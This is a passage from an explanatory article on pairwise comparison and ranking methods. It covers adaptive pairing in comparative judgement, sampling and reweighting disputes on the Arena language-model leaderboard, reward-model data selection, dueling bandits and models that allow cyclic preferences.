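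In 2018, the developers Rangel-Smith and Lynch accepted that the inflation was real under some conditions and proposed changes, which Kimbell summarises. In their simulations of 100 items, inflation was greatest in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent. They recommended comparing items 1.5 to 2.5 log-odds apart instead of 0.67, with at least 15 rounds at 1.5 and 12 at 2.5. Answers about more widely spaced pairs are less informative, carrying about 60% of the maximum information at 1.5 compared with 90% at 0.67.

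The wider distance would also have helped in the lock-in example, although the developers were addressing a different problem. If the organiser always asks about the pair whose gap is closest to a target of 0.67, the missing pair stays missing after all three starts. With a target of 1.5, the organiser asks about the missing pair next in all three cases.

Bramley told Kimbell in 2020 that the proposed settings were sensible and agreed that 15 rounds should remove the inflation at a distance of 1.5. But he questioned whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble, since random pairing gives a secure result with some extra rounds. Rangel-Smith and Lynch had found that adaptive pairing could save about ten rounds, but only with judges who separated the items very sharply, and Bramley thought a much smaller spread of scores was realistic. Hamilton and Tawn report that No More Marking, the largest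 platform for comparative judgement, had stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme because of the inflation. They think this caution reduces efficiency and would prefer to correct the estimates.

Later data fit the idea that adaptive pairing inflates reliability. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, recalculated the reliability of 101 judging sessions from the original answers. Reliability averaged 0.92 in the 19 adaptive sessions and 0.85 in 32 non-adaptive sessions in the same range (below 52 comparisons per item). The sessions also differed in their items and judges, so the gap doesn't measure the inflation exactly. Because of the inflation, they based their reliability analysis on the 64 sessions known to be non-adaptive. They concluded that about ten comparisons per item are generally sufficient and that researchers should aim for a reliability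 of at least 0.8.

The company that now sells the adaptive software has nevertheless adopted this advice. RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* says the inflation was real but has since been addressed, and cites a spoken-language study in which other measures supported the high reliability. It recommends starting with about ten comparisons per item and a target reliability of 0.8. The evidence for those numbers comes from sessions without adaptive pairing, and ten comparisons are fewer than the 12 to 15 rounds the developers recommended in 2018. Crompvoets and colleagues suggest 41 comparisons per item for an accurate reliability estimate, and their simulations used random pairing after an initial ring. RM Compare's *What the latest ACJ research means for real‑world assessment* (2026) calls the results of a newer study of university law essays encouraging, but notes that the study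 raises practical design questions.

The dispute shows that adaptive pairing can create false confidence in a set of scores, but it is only indirect evidence about cycles. The simulated judges either chose at random or followed a true set of scores, so none of the simulations included a cycle. The experiment with English essays measured the reliability of the scores, not whether the judges' preferences were cyclic. Still, if random answers can produce a reliability above 0.8, high reliability can't rule out cycles either.

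In the running example, with 100 queries on each of the two pairs, the reliability formula gives more than 0.9 for each of the three locked-in rankings. Two organisers who started with different pairs would both report excellent reliability, but their scores would have a correlation of −0.3 or −0.8, depending on which pairs they started with.

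## Language-model leaderboards and reward-model training

A language-model leaderboard runs indefinitely with a changing set of models, whereas a session of comparative judgement has a fixed set of essays and an end. New models join the leaderboard every week, the operators retire old ones, and the pairing distribution shifts each time. In reward-model training, many pairs of answers appear only once. Both uses normally rely on the Bradley-Terry model, so their results depend on which pairs people judged.

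### How Arena chooses pairs

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena. Visitors write the prompts and vote, but the operators choose which two models are compared. Their original paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), proposed sampling algorithms to rank the models with few votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues say the method favors pairs with few votes and pairs with high variance.

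A simple rule with this aim selects each pair in proportion to how much one more vote would shrink the standard error of its win rate. For a near-tie, one more vote shrinks it by 0.19 percentage points if the pair has 25 votes and by 0.025 points if it has 100, so the rule selects the pair with 25 votes about eight times as often. How close the two models are matters much less. In the long run, a near-tie would get only about 1.2 times as many votes as a pair whose favorite wins 90% of the time. The rule therefore ends up giving pairs close to equal shares of the votes, and with equal shares the ranking follows the average win rate.

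Singh and colleagues found that Arena did not appear to follow its proposed method in practice. In 2025, LMArena explained that it showed the best models more often because visitors want good answers, and new models more often because they need votes quickly. The current policy is closer to equal sampling. It typically gives every public model the same chance of selection, with adjustments such as extra battles for new and leading models (Arena, 2026). Two unreleased models are never paired, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models.

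Since May 2026, Arena has also collected votes by converting 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Visitors in these battles favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley-Terry fit. Random pairing alone would not have removed the second bias, because that bias depends on what the visitor was reading before the battle.

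### Reweighting the votes

Since July 2025, Arena has also weighted battles after collecting the votes, in inverse proportion to how often they appear. Arena says in its policy that the scores therefore remain unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set".

If judgments were additive, the scores would approach the same values with or without the weights, and weighting would mostly add noise. When judgments are not additive, the weights determine which of the possible rankings Arena publishes. In the running example, weighting would turn the design with shares of 45%, 45% and 10% into the equal-share design and cut A's lead over C from 1.02 to 0.27 log-odds. The weighted scores are unbiased in the sense that they approach those of an equal-share design, but they still predict the wrong winner between A and C.

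The correction reduces precision. With those shares, 1,000 reweighted votes give roughly the same precision as 620 equally weighted ones, which makes confidence intervals about 27% wider. Arena reported wider intervals and more tied ranks when it introduced the change.

Weighting also can't create votes for pairs that were never compared, and even with equal weights, the ranking depends on which models are in the pool. A company that enters several similar models increases the influence of comparisons against that kind of model, as the duplicate of C did in the running example. Arena may retire a model when a newer one from the same series appears, which limits near-copies in new battles, but old battles against retired models still count towards the remaining models' scores.

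### The dispute over sampling and removal

Singh and colleagues assembled data on about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. The highest daily sampling rate they observed was 34%, for models from OpenAI or Google. That was about ten times the highest rate for the research institute Allen AI. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

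They also found that Arena had removed 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, and that its official list of retired models had only 47 entries. Of the models removed without announcement, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source.

Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve the experience for visitors, and that the largest companies often have several of the best models. It also objected that an estimate of 8.8% for open models left out open-weight ones, and put the figure for all open models at 40.9%. The figures from Singh and colleagues, 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, add up to a similar 38.6%.

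Another disagreement concerned private testing. Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased variants from Meta before the launch of Llama 4, and argued that a company can raise its score by publishing only the best of many variants. Arena estimated this gain at about 11 Elo points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks as new votes arrive. A rough calculation gives a gain of the same order of magnitude. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high.

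Removing models is potentially more serious for the ranking than sampling pairs unequally, because operators can give more weight to the few votes on a rarely sampled pair. If they retire A from the running example before C arrives, visitors never compare A with C. The scores then wrongly favor A, and reweighting the existing votes cannot reveal the error. Singh and colleagues likewise argue that removals can violate the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model and make rankings unreliable.

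Unequal sampling also affects training data, because a developer whose models appear more often collects more of the visitors' prompts and can train on them. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has 500 questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result does not measure a gain among human voters.

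Arena has since adopted some of the suggestions. It now keeps a public list of the models it retires from battles, and it marks a score as preliminary if the model was in anonymous testing before its release.

### How few votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of a leaderboard. Because trying every subset would take too long, they estimated how much each vote affected the score gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and fitted the scores again. Refitting confirms every change the method reports, though the method can miss a smaller set of votes.

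| Data | Votes or games removed to change first place | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| Men's professional tennis | 6 | 278 | 2.2% |
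| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena swapped the ranks of two versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the second-place version had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing a third vote changed which models were in the top five.

Such upsets have the most influence because a vote changes a score in proportion to the prediction error. The error is 0.5 for a defeat in an even match and 0.8 for a defeat of an 80% favorite. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes, with an average information of 0.2 per vote. Removing two defeats in which it was an 80% favorite would raise its score by about 0.3 Elo points, while its standard error is about 5.5 points. If two votes can change the order of two models, the models were already practically tied.

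The result is therefore a reason not to read much into first place, but it is not evidence of cycles, because the ranking of two nearly equal models would be just as fragile if judgments were perfectly additive. MT-bench has only six models and uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. Huang and colleagues think the questions and judges explain its stability, although rankings are also more stable when score gaps are wide.

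### Votes between near-copies

Arena's votes contain one clear departure from additivity. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1,799,991 votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. They sorted the pairs by family relationship before looking at the votes, and added a multiplier k to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds of i over j = k × (s(i) − s(j))

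For unrelated models, k is 1. A larger k means votes are more one-sided than the score gap predicts. With k = 1.37, a predicted win probability of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%.

| Relationship | Pairs | Multiplier, ties dropped | 95% interval | Ties as half a win each | Newer votes, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
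| Other models from one company | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 non-tied votes, but their results against other models implied a win rate of 60.3%.

This is probably because near-copies share most of their strengths and quirks, so voters judge them on the few details that differ. When voters compare unrelated models, matters of taste add more variation and move the result closer to 50%. If answers from unrelated models vary independently, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between two versions of one model. It isn't possible to tell from the votes whether this correlation comes from the answers themselves or from groups of voters who like or dislike a whole family of models.

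Bakshi and colleagues tested several other explanations. Because Arena shows new models often after launch, they fitted separate scores for each week, which gave a multiplier of 1.36 for versions of one model. Dropping each model's first four weeks raised it to 1.64. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. How ties are counted matters more. Voters declared a tie in 44% of votes between versions of one model, compared with 35% between unrelated models, and counting ties as half a win roughly halves the effect. The 2025 votes fit the pattern, and a test on them rejects plain Bradley-Terry overall (p = 0.004), but there are too few votes to establish each multiplier separately.

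A positive multiplier changes the size of the gap between two models but not which one is ahead, so it cannot produce a cycle. It still gives the comparisons a cyclic part. Related models are about 0.5 log-odds apart on average. At that gap, a multiplier of 1.37 adds 0.185 to their direct comparison and nothing to their comparisons with an unrelated model. The cyclic part for these three models is then 0.062, about the same as in the weak cycle among the image generators.

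The choice of pairs can now change the ranking even without a cycle. Suppose a new version scores 0.5 above the old one, which scores 0.1 above a rival. If an organiser used the new version as a fixed baseline, the rival would lose to it by 0.6 and the old version by 0.685, which is more than the old version's 0.5 score gap. The organiser would then wrongly rank the rival above the old version.

### The practical size of the problem on Arena

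This error has little effect on Arena's ranking because about 89% of its votes are between unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues applied their correction to the 2024 votes, the rank correlation with the original scores was 0.9999. Models moved by 2.2 Elo points on average and by 8 at most, and no two models from the same family swapped places. In the smaller 2025 collection, a correction based on the similarity of the answers' text moved some models by up to 21 points.

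Sampling error is often larger than these shifts. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena cited a model that was submitted twice and scored 1069 and 1054, with margins of error of around 20 points or more. Statistical models that allow cycles did little to improve predictions. Bakshi and colleagues tried several flexible models, including one of this kind, and none reduced the prediction error on new votes by more than 0.0002 per vote, out of a total of about 1.05. The family-based correction reduced it by about 0.001, nearly all from better predictions of ties. When they fixed the correction on the 2024 votes and applied it to the 2025 language models, they could not establish that it predicted winners any better.

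The mix of pairs on Arena therefore seems to matter little to a visitor who wants to know roughly which models are best. A developer choosing between two versions of its own model has more reason to care. On new votes, the ordinary scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even. More votes against other opponents don't remove the error. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, predictions from such votes stayed 2.5 percentage points off no matter how many votes were used, while about 260 direct votes measured the win rate to within 3 points. Arena requires every battle to include a public model, so a developer testing two unreleased versions there can't get direct votes between them and has to rely on the indirect comparison.

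These findings concern votes pooled over all kinds of prompts. They don't show whether preferences among answers to a single prompt form cycles, which is what matters for reward models.

### One pair per prompt

A reward model learns from records that each contain a prompt, the answer a judge chose and the answer the judge rejected. Training usually uses the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the network until the chosen answers tend to score higher. If each prompt has only one pair of answers, the comparison graph consists of isolated links, however many prompts there are. The data therefore can't show whether people's preferences among the possible answers to a prompt form cycles.

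More answers per prompt create loops only if judges compare more pairs than it takes to connect the answers.

When a judge ranks four answers, the developer gets six pairwise comparisons at once, but a ranking cannot record a cycle. A judge who compared each pair separately could make the six choices in 64 ways, only 24 of which correspond to a ranking. If the answers were equally good and every choice were a coin toss, 62.5% of judges would produce at least one cycle. If asked for a ranking instead, they would all have to report a consistent order. Rankings from several judges can still produce a majority cycle, as in Condorcet's example, but only if the judges rank the same answers and the developer keeps their rankings separate long enough to count the majorities.

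When judges pick only the best of three answers, the results depend on the selection in a different way. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with four language models as judges and 200 prompts. When they replaced an unrelated third answer with a near-copy of the first, the log-odds of judges choosing the second answer over the first rose by 0.10 on average, because the near-copy took choices mainly from the first. Within individual prompts, the average shift was only 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero, so part of the effect came from pooling prompts on which related models do well or badly together.

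### Links between prompts

Isolated pairs still influence one another, because a reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Suppose a simple reward model gives each answer points for being detailed, concise or friendly, and each answer has just one of these traits. Three groups of prompts provide the training data:

- In the first group, judges prefer detailed answers to concise ones 70% of the time.
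- In the second, they prefer concise answers to friendly ones 70% of the time.
- In the third, they prefer friendly answers to detailed ones 60% of the time.

No single prompt has a loop, but the traits form the same loop as in the running example. The model gives each trait only one score, so the three differences around the loop must sum to zero. The highest-scoring trait therefore depends on how many training pairs come from each group. With equal numbers, detailed answers score highest. If 70% of the pairs come from the third group and 15% from each of the others, friendly answers score highest. In the experiment by Procaccia and colleagues with descriptions of Paris, near-duplicates similarly changed the mix of pairs and therefore the preferred theme.

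The contradiction would show up as a poor fit, but it would not prove that anyone has cyclic preferences. Judges may want detail in answers about medicine and friendliness in answers about birthdays. A larger network could learn this from the prompts and fit all three groups, and the apparent cycle would disappear. Researchers need all three comparisons for the same prompt to distinguish a cycle from preferences that change between prompts.

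Near-copies raise a related question in reward-model training, where developers often compare two answers from the same model. If judges separate these answers more sharply than answers from different models, using one formula for both kinds of pair would misstate the reward gaps. Bakshi and colleagues found a multiplier of 1.17 for same-model pairs in human judgments of summaries, but the effect wasn't clear in the training portion alone. They consider the question unresolved, partly because a reward model scores answers to one prompt, while an Arena score averages over many.

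### How Skywork selects pairs for labelling

Since poor fit is visible, developers can direct labelling towards it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, did this for a family of eight reward models. They started from 40 million existing preference pairs and kept 26 million. Each of the eight rounds in their first stage worked roughly as follows:

1. Train a Bradley-Terry reward model on pairs labelled by language models.
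2. Test it on pairs that people have checked, and record the probability p that it gives to the human choice.
3. For each checked pair, retrieve similar pairs from an unchecked pool, with more of them where the reward model did badly.
4. Have several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

The number retrieved is 8 if p is at most 50%, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up.

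| Probability given to the human choice | Similar pairs retrieved |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 60% | 4 |
| 90% | 1 |

Skywork's rule distinguishes a confident mistake from a confident success, whereas a near-tie rule treats predictions of 10% and 90% alike because p(1 − p) is 0.09 for both. Skywork's rule is therefore less prone to the lock-in described earlier, where the organiser keeps asking about pairs that the scores already fit. But it measures similarity by the prompt and a description of the task, and the retrieved pairs usually belong to other prompts. It doesn't select the missing comparisons among answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't complete triads.

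The second stage filters the remaining millions of pairs without human labelling. One check uses a "gold" reward model, trained only on pairs that people had verified. A pair passes if its label agrees with this model and also with either the best model from the first stage or the language-model judges. Because every passing label agrees with the gold model's scores, the passing labels for one prompt can't form a cycle. The check removes cycles whether the rejected labels were mistakes or real preferences.

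### What Skywork reports about intransitivity

Liu and colleagues describe human preferences as often intransitive and use the Bradley-Terry model as a smooth approximation to a "noisy, partially intransitive preference graph". They expect cycles mostly among near-ties, on subjective tasks and where groups of annotators disagree. About three quarters of their pairs concern objective questions and about three quarters are uncontroversial, so they expect most cycles in the remaining quarter. In their view, the retrieval rule finds the difficult regions and the filter corrects contradictory labels there.

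Labels from the full procedure matched human judgments on 93% of objective pairs and 84% of subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation without the procedure. After the filter, agreement was 86% on the pairs the researchers kept and 92% on those whose labels they reversed. These figures suggest cleaner labels, but they do not measure the number of cycles. Three labels that each match the majority can still form a cycle, and a wrong label need not be part of one. The researchers also acknowledge that their guidelines for annotators may fail to capture minority preferences, and disagreement between groups is one source of majority cycles.

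The best of the resulting reward models beat all earlier open models on seven benchmarks. In the relevant comparison, adding human-labelled examples to the language models' instructions raised the average score by 0.9 points. The researchers did not compare error-driven selection of new pairs with random selection, so the results don't isolate the effect of choosing pairs by error.

None of the experiments on active selection for reward models described so far measured cycles, and neither did the study by Oh and colleagues, who trained language models directly on preferences. A test would have to collect all three comparisons among three answers to the same prompt, from enough judges, under both active and random selection. Detecting a cycle as strong as the running example takes about 25 votes per pair, so a million judgments would cover some 13,000 prompts instead of a million.

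## Query methods and corrections that allow for cycles

When judgments form a cycle, "the best item" can be defined in more than one way, and each definition calls for different queries. An organiser who wants to allow for cycles therefore has to choose a definition before choosing pairs.

### Four targets

A Condorcet winner is an item that beats every other item more than half the time. The running example (A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70%, C beats A 60%) has none, because each item usually loses to one of the others. The Copeland score counts how many opponents an item beats. Each item in the example beats one opponent, so all three tie. Their average win rates differ, at 0.55 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.45 for C.

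In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) propose a fourth target, the von Neumann winner. It is a lottery over the items, and an item drawn from it has at least an even chance against any opponent. In the running example, the lottery draws A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. Against A, it wins 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 50% of queries, and it also wins 50% against B and against C. In a three-item cycle, each item's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. B has the second-best average win rate but gets the smallest probability, because C's margin over A is the narrowest.

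Such a lottery always exists. Suppose two players each secretly choose an item, and a judge's answer decides who wins. The rules treat both players alike, so by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, each has a lottery that guarantees at least an even chance of winning. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always draws it.

Changes to the pool affect the targets differently. The table shows the effect of adding either a duplicate of C or a weak item F, which loses to A and B 60% of the time and to C every time.

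| Target | Original three | With a duplicate of C | With F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | None | None | None |
| Most opponents beaten | A, B and C tie | B | A, B and C tie |
| Highest average win rate | A | B | C |
| Lottery | A 40%, B 20%, C 40% | A 40%, B 20%, C and its duplicate share 40% | A 40%, B 20%, C 40% |

Dudík and colleagues point out that duplicates can change both the Copeland winner and the item with the highest average win rate. Duplicates do not change the lottery's total for C. Adding an item that loses to every other item can change only which item has the highest average win rate. Every target depends on the pool to some extent. Removing any one item from the running example eliminates the cycle and makes one of the remaining two a Condorcet winner.

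A lottery suits a search engine or a chatbot, which can show different results to different people, but it is much less useful to an examiner who has to rank essays. The average win rate is the obvious choice for that purpose, if the organiser can justify the pool of opponents.

### Dueling bandits

Computer scientists study the choice of pairs as the dueling-bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly picks two items, records which one wins and chooses what to compare next. The name refers to a gambler choosing between trying new slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and playing the best one so far.

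Some of these programs aim to find the target with as few queries as possible. Others minimise regret, a penalty for showing people inferior items. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, give the usual definition. If i* is the best item, a query between i and j adds

regret = ½ × [(p(i*,i) − ½) + (p(i*,j) − ½)]

If the best item beats the two items shown 70% and 60% of the time, the query adds 0.15 to the regret, the average of the two margins above 50%. Regret makes sense for a website whose visitors use the answers, but with a panel of paid judges, every query costs about the same whichever items are shown.

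The proofs show how regret grows with the number of items, K, and the number of queries, T, but they omit constant factors, which can be large when items are close.

| Target | Method | Proven cost, up to constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| Item with nearly the highest average win rate | Random opponents | K queries |
| Ranking by approximate average win rate | Random opponents | K log K queries |
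| Condorcet winner | RUCB | Regret of K² + K log T |
| Condorcet winner | RMED | Regret of K log T |
| Copeland winner | Double Thompson sampling | Regret of K² log T |

To estimate an item's average win rate, the program compares it with opponents drawn at random. Each result is an unbiased estimate of that average, even when there are cycles. This can waste queries when a pool has a few similar leaders and many weak items, because the leaders beat the weak items equally often. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a method for this case that focuses on the few opponents against which the leaders' results differ.

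The good growth rates also do not reflect how close the averages can be. In a round robin on the running example, it takes about 1,000 votes per pair to have an 80% chance of establishing that A's average win rate is above B's, but only 25 to detect the cycle. An organiser can therefore know that the judgments are cyclic long before knowing which item has the best average.

RUCB (relative upper confidence bound) looks for a Condorcet winner:

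1. Calculate a confidence interval for every pair's win probability.
2. List the items that could still be the winner, meaning that the upper end of the interval is above 50% against every opponent.
3. Pick one of them at random and compare it with the opponent that, on the most optimistic estimate, looks strongest against it.

A single clear defeat removes an item from the list, so there is little reason to compare the losers with each other. The program may miss cycles among them, but those cycles can't change which item is the Condorcet winner. In the running example, every item eventually loses clearly to another, so the list becomes empty and the guarantee no longer applies.

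RMED (relative minimum empirical divergence) relies on the same assumption and, according to Busa-Fekete and colleagues, achieves the lowest possible regret in the long run, including the constant factor.

Double Thompson sampling drops the assumption and looks for the item with the highest Copeland score. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each unknown quantity and acts as if it were true, and the double version uses these draws to choose both items in each comparison. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) gives the bound in the table. For 20 items, K² is 400 and K is 20. This is an upper bound for one method, so it doesn't prove that every Copeland method scales this poorly. The Copeland score also counts a 51% victory as much as a 90% one, so the winner can depend on near-ties that take thousands of votes to settle.

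To find the lottery, Dudík and colleagues run two copies of an ordinary bandit program against each other. Each copy picks an item, and the judge's answer rewards one copy and penalises the other. In their version, the copies choose among policies, which are rules for picking an item based on context such as a user's search query. Regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, but computing time grows in direct proportion to that number. Two other algorithms in the paper avoid this growth in computing time by relying on a standard classification program.

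Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the answers this method collects would be misleading. If both copies settle on the lottery for the running example and draw independently, A against C gets half of the queries between different items and the other two pairs get a quarter each. Every item then wins half its queries overall, so all three fitted scores are equal.

### The cheapest way to reject each loser

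The cost-aware method of Gharat and colleagues also looks for a Condorcet winner, but accounts for some language models costing more to run than others. The organiser sets an acceptable chance of error, and the method aims to stay within it at the lowest total cost.

To identify the winner, the program has to reject every other item, and one opponent that beats an item is enough to reject it. The best opponent provides the most evidence per unit of cost:

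evidence per unit of cost = d(p, ½) / (combined cost of the two items)

Here p is the losing item's win probability, and d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence introduced earlier, which measures how easy it is to tell p from an even chance. If each loser has a single best opponent, the ideal plan uses only one pair per loser.

In one of the paper's examples, the first item beats the second 63% of the time and the third 65% of the time, and the second beats the third 60% of the time. If all three items cost the same, the ideal plan compares the first with each of the others. If the first item costs four times as much as each of the others, the ideal plan no longer compares it with the third and uses 63% of the queries to compare the second with the third.

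If the losers form a cycle, a method that assumes a Condorcet winner exists may identify it without querying it at all. Suppose we add an item W to the running example that beats A, B and C 55% of the time each, and all items cost the same. A is then the best opponent for rejecting B, B for rejecting C, and C for rejecting A. The ideal plan therefore compares only the three pairs in the cycle and identifies W by elimination. For a 1% chance of error, the theoretical minimum is about 240 queries, compared with about 1,930 if the organiser uses only pairs that include W. But this plan collects no direct evidence for W, so its result is reliable only if a Condorcet winner exists.

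The algorithm only approximates the ideal plan because it has to estimate the win probabilities as it goes. To avoid abandoning a pair because of misleading early answers, it queries every pair at least roughly √t times in the first t queries. After 10,000 queries, each pair has received at least about 100, which is enough to detect a cycle as strong as the running example but far too few to detect the weak one among the image generators.

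Gharat and colleagues tested the method in simulations based on four tables of human votes between AI models. It cost 2.4% to 5.9% less than the same algorithm without cost information, although the 99.7% intervals overlap for all four tables. The savings were much larger in the three-item example when the best item was very expensive. A variant with a different stopping rule cost even less on all four tables.

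### Models with more than one number per item

Dueling bandits avoid scores, but they need direct answers about many pairs. Another approach keeps a model that can predict pairs nobody has compared, and gives each item enough numbers to represent a cycle. A simple version adds two coordinates, u and v, to the score:

log-odds of i over j = s(i) − s(j) + u(i) × v(j) − u(j) × v(i)

The extra term changes sign when the items swap places, as log-odds must. One way to reproduce the running example is to keep the scores from the split into score differences and a cyclic part (0.147, 0 and −0.147) and place A, B and C evenly around a circle of radius 0.90. The extra term is then 0.700 for each link of the cycle, which equals the cyclic part.

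With three items, a model that uses three numbers per item has more numbers than there are pairs. With 100 items, it has 300 numbers for 4,950 pairs, so it can predict many pairs from few answers, but only if the cycles follow a simple pattern. Adding coordinates allows more complicated patterns but requires more data.

Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, avoid fixing the number of coordinates. They estimate the whole table of log-odds and limit its nuclear norm, which adds up the strengths of the separate patterns that make up the table. The limit leaves room for a few strong patterns and many faint ones. They prove that the mean squared error of the predicted win probabilities is at most of the order of

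C / √(f × n)

where n is the number of items, f the share of pairs that are compared, and C the allowed complexity. No method can improve on this rate in general. The main theorem assumes that all pairs have roughly equal chances of being compared, which rules out most adaptive designs, though a weaker version of the result survives without this assumption.

On professional matches in the computer game StarCraft II, the model predicted 76.6% of held-out results correctly, compared with 71.3% for Bradley-Terry. On men's tennis it did slightly worse, at 65.2% against 65.8%. Lee and Chen suggest that StarCraft players can choose between very different strategies, while top tennis players need a game without weaknesses.

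They also report that 70% of all triples of StarCraft players violate stochastic transitivity under the fitted model. This figure is weak evidence of cycles, because their definition corresponds to strong transitivity, which can fail without a cycle. If the log-odds were unrelated random numbers, 75% of triples would violate it. Only 1.9% of the pairs had ever played each other, so the model extrapolated nearly all the log-odds behind the figure.

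Some of the improvement in predictions may come from how the researchers split the data rather than from modeling cycles. The matches span several years, and the researchers held out a random selection instead of the latest ones. If a player was in good form during a series of matches against one opponent, some of those matches were probably in the training data and others in the test data. A model that can fit pair-specific results can then predict the test matches better even if no cycle exists.

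*Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2021) adds a correction to the score difference of each pair. To limit the number of different corrections, the model sorts the pairs into a few groups that each share one value, and the data determine the number of groups. In each of nine seasons of American League baseball, the model predicted held-out games better than Bradley-Terry. Its total improvement over coin-tossing was 2.8 times that of Bradley-Terry, but both improvements were small. Coin-tossing has a log loss of 0.693 per game, which the model reduced by an average of 0.047 and Bradley-Terry by 0.017.

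The same model can correct for uneven schedules. Spearing and colleagues rank each team by its average predicted win probability against all the others, so that frequent opponents don't count more than rare ones. In 2018, Tampa Bay often played Baltimore, a weak team that won 11 of their 19 games. Tampa Bay ranked sixth under Bradley-Terry and fifth after the correction. Tests support the model's predictions, but no independent ranking exists to check whether fifth is right. If two teams never meet, the data contain no information about that pair's correction.

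### Cyclic preference models for language models

A similar formula can replace the single score in a reward model. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a network that gives every answer both a reward and a vector. The predicted log-odds that one answer is preferred to another are the difference between their rewards plus a cyclic term calculated from their vectors. The weight of the cyclic term depends on the prompt.

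An earlier design, the General Preference Model, used only vectors. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of dimensions, there are cycles for which this model cannot represent another answer that beats every member. In two dimensions, a vector on the circle beats only the vectors within the next half-turn. Three members of a cycle spread around the circle never all fit within one half-turn, so no vector beats all three. The combined model can represent an answer that does by giving it a high reward.

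The researchers tested this on artificial preferences among four answers, three in a cycle and one that beat them all. Half of the six pairs include the dominant answer, so a model that recognises only that answer and guesses on the other pairs gets 75% right on average. The combined model reached this level faster than the vector-only model, then learned the cycle with higher final accuracy.

The results on real preferences are less conclusive. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the combined model scored 57.6% with a small base model, compared with 56.4% for the best vector-only version and 55.9% for Bradley-Terry. With a larger base model, it scored 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for both. The test mostly involves picking the best of four answers, which doesn't require a model of cycles. Removing one component from the combined model sometimes raised or lowered its score by similar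 amounts. The vectors' average was also far from zero, so the term meant to capture cycles captured some ordinary score differences too. The gains may therefore come from a more flexible network rather than from cycles in the judges' preferences.

Training a chatbot on such a model requires a target other than the highest reward. Several methods look for an equilibrium of the game that defines the von Neumann winner. The equilibrium is a lottery over answers, which a chatbot can implement because it samples its answers. Huang and colleagues start training with the reward part of the model and phase in the cyclic term. With the small preference model, the chatbot's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 44.75%, 1.75 points higher than when they used the full model from the start. Language models judged the answers, so the gain isn't direct evidence about people.

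*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) examines in theory how much the choice of target matters. Its method replaces an answer with one drawn from the original chatbot's distribution, giving more weight to answers that judges prefer to the current one, and repeats this until the distribution stops changing. If preferences are close to additive, the first step matches ordinary reward-based training, and the second step includes the main effect of the cyclic part of the preferences.

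The running example suggests that the choice of method can make little difference even when the cycle is strong. Suppose the original chatbot gives A, B and C equally often, and each method uses the log-odds with its standard penalty for moving away from the original. Reward-based training, Koriyama and Liang's method and the equilibrium method all produce A 38% to 39% of the time, B 31% to 33% and C 29% to 31%. Without the penalty, the equilibrium method would produce A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, so a weaker penalty would make the cycle matter more.

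### Why plain Elo often predicts better

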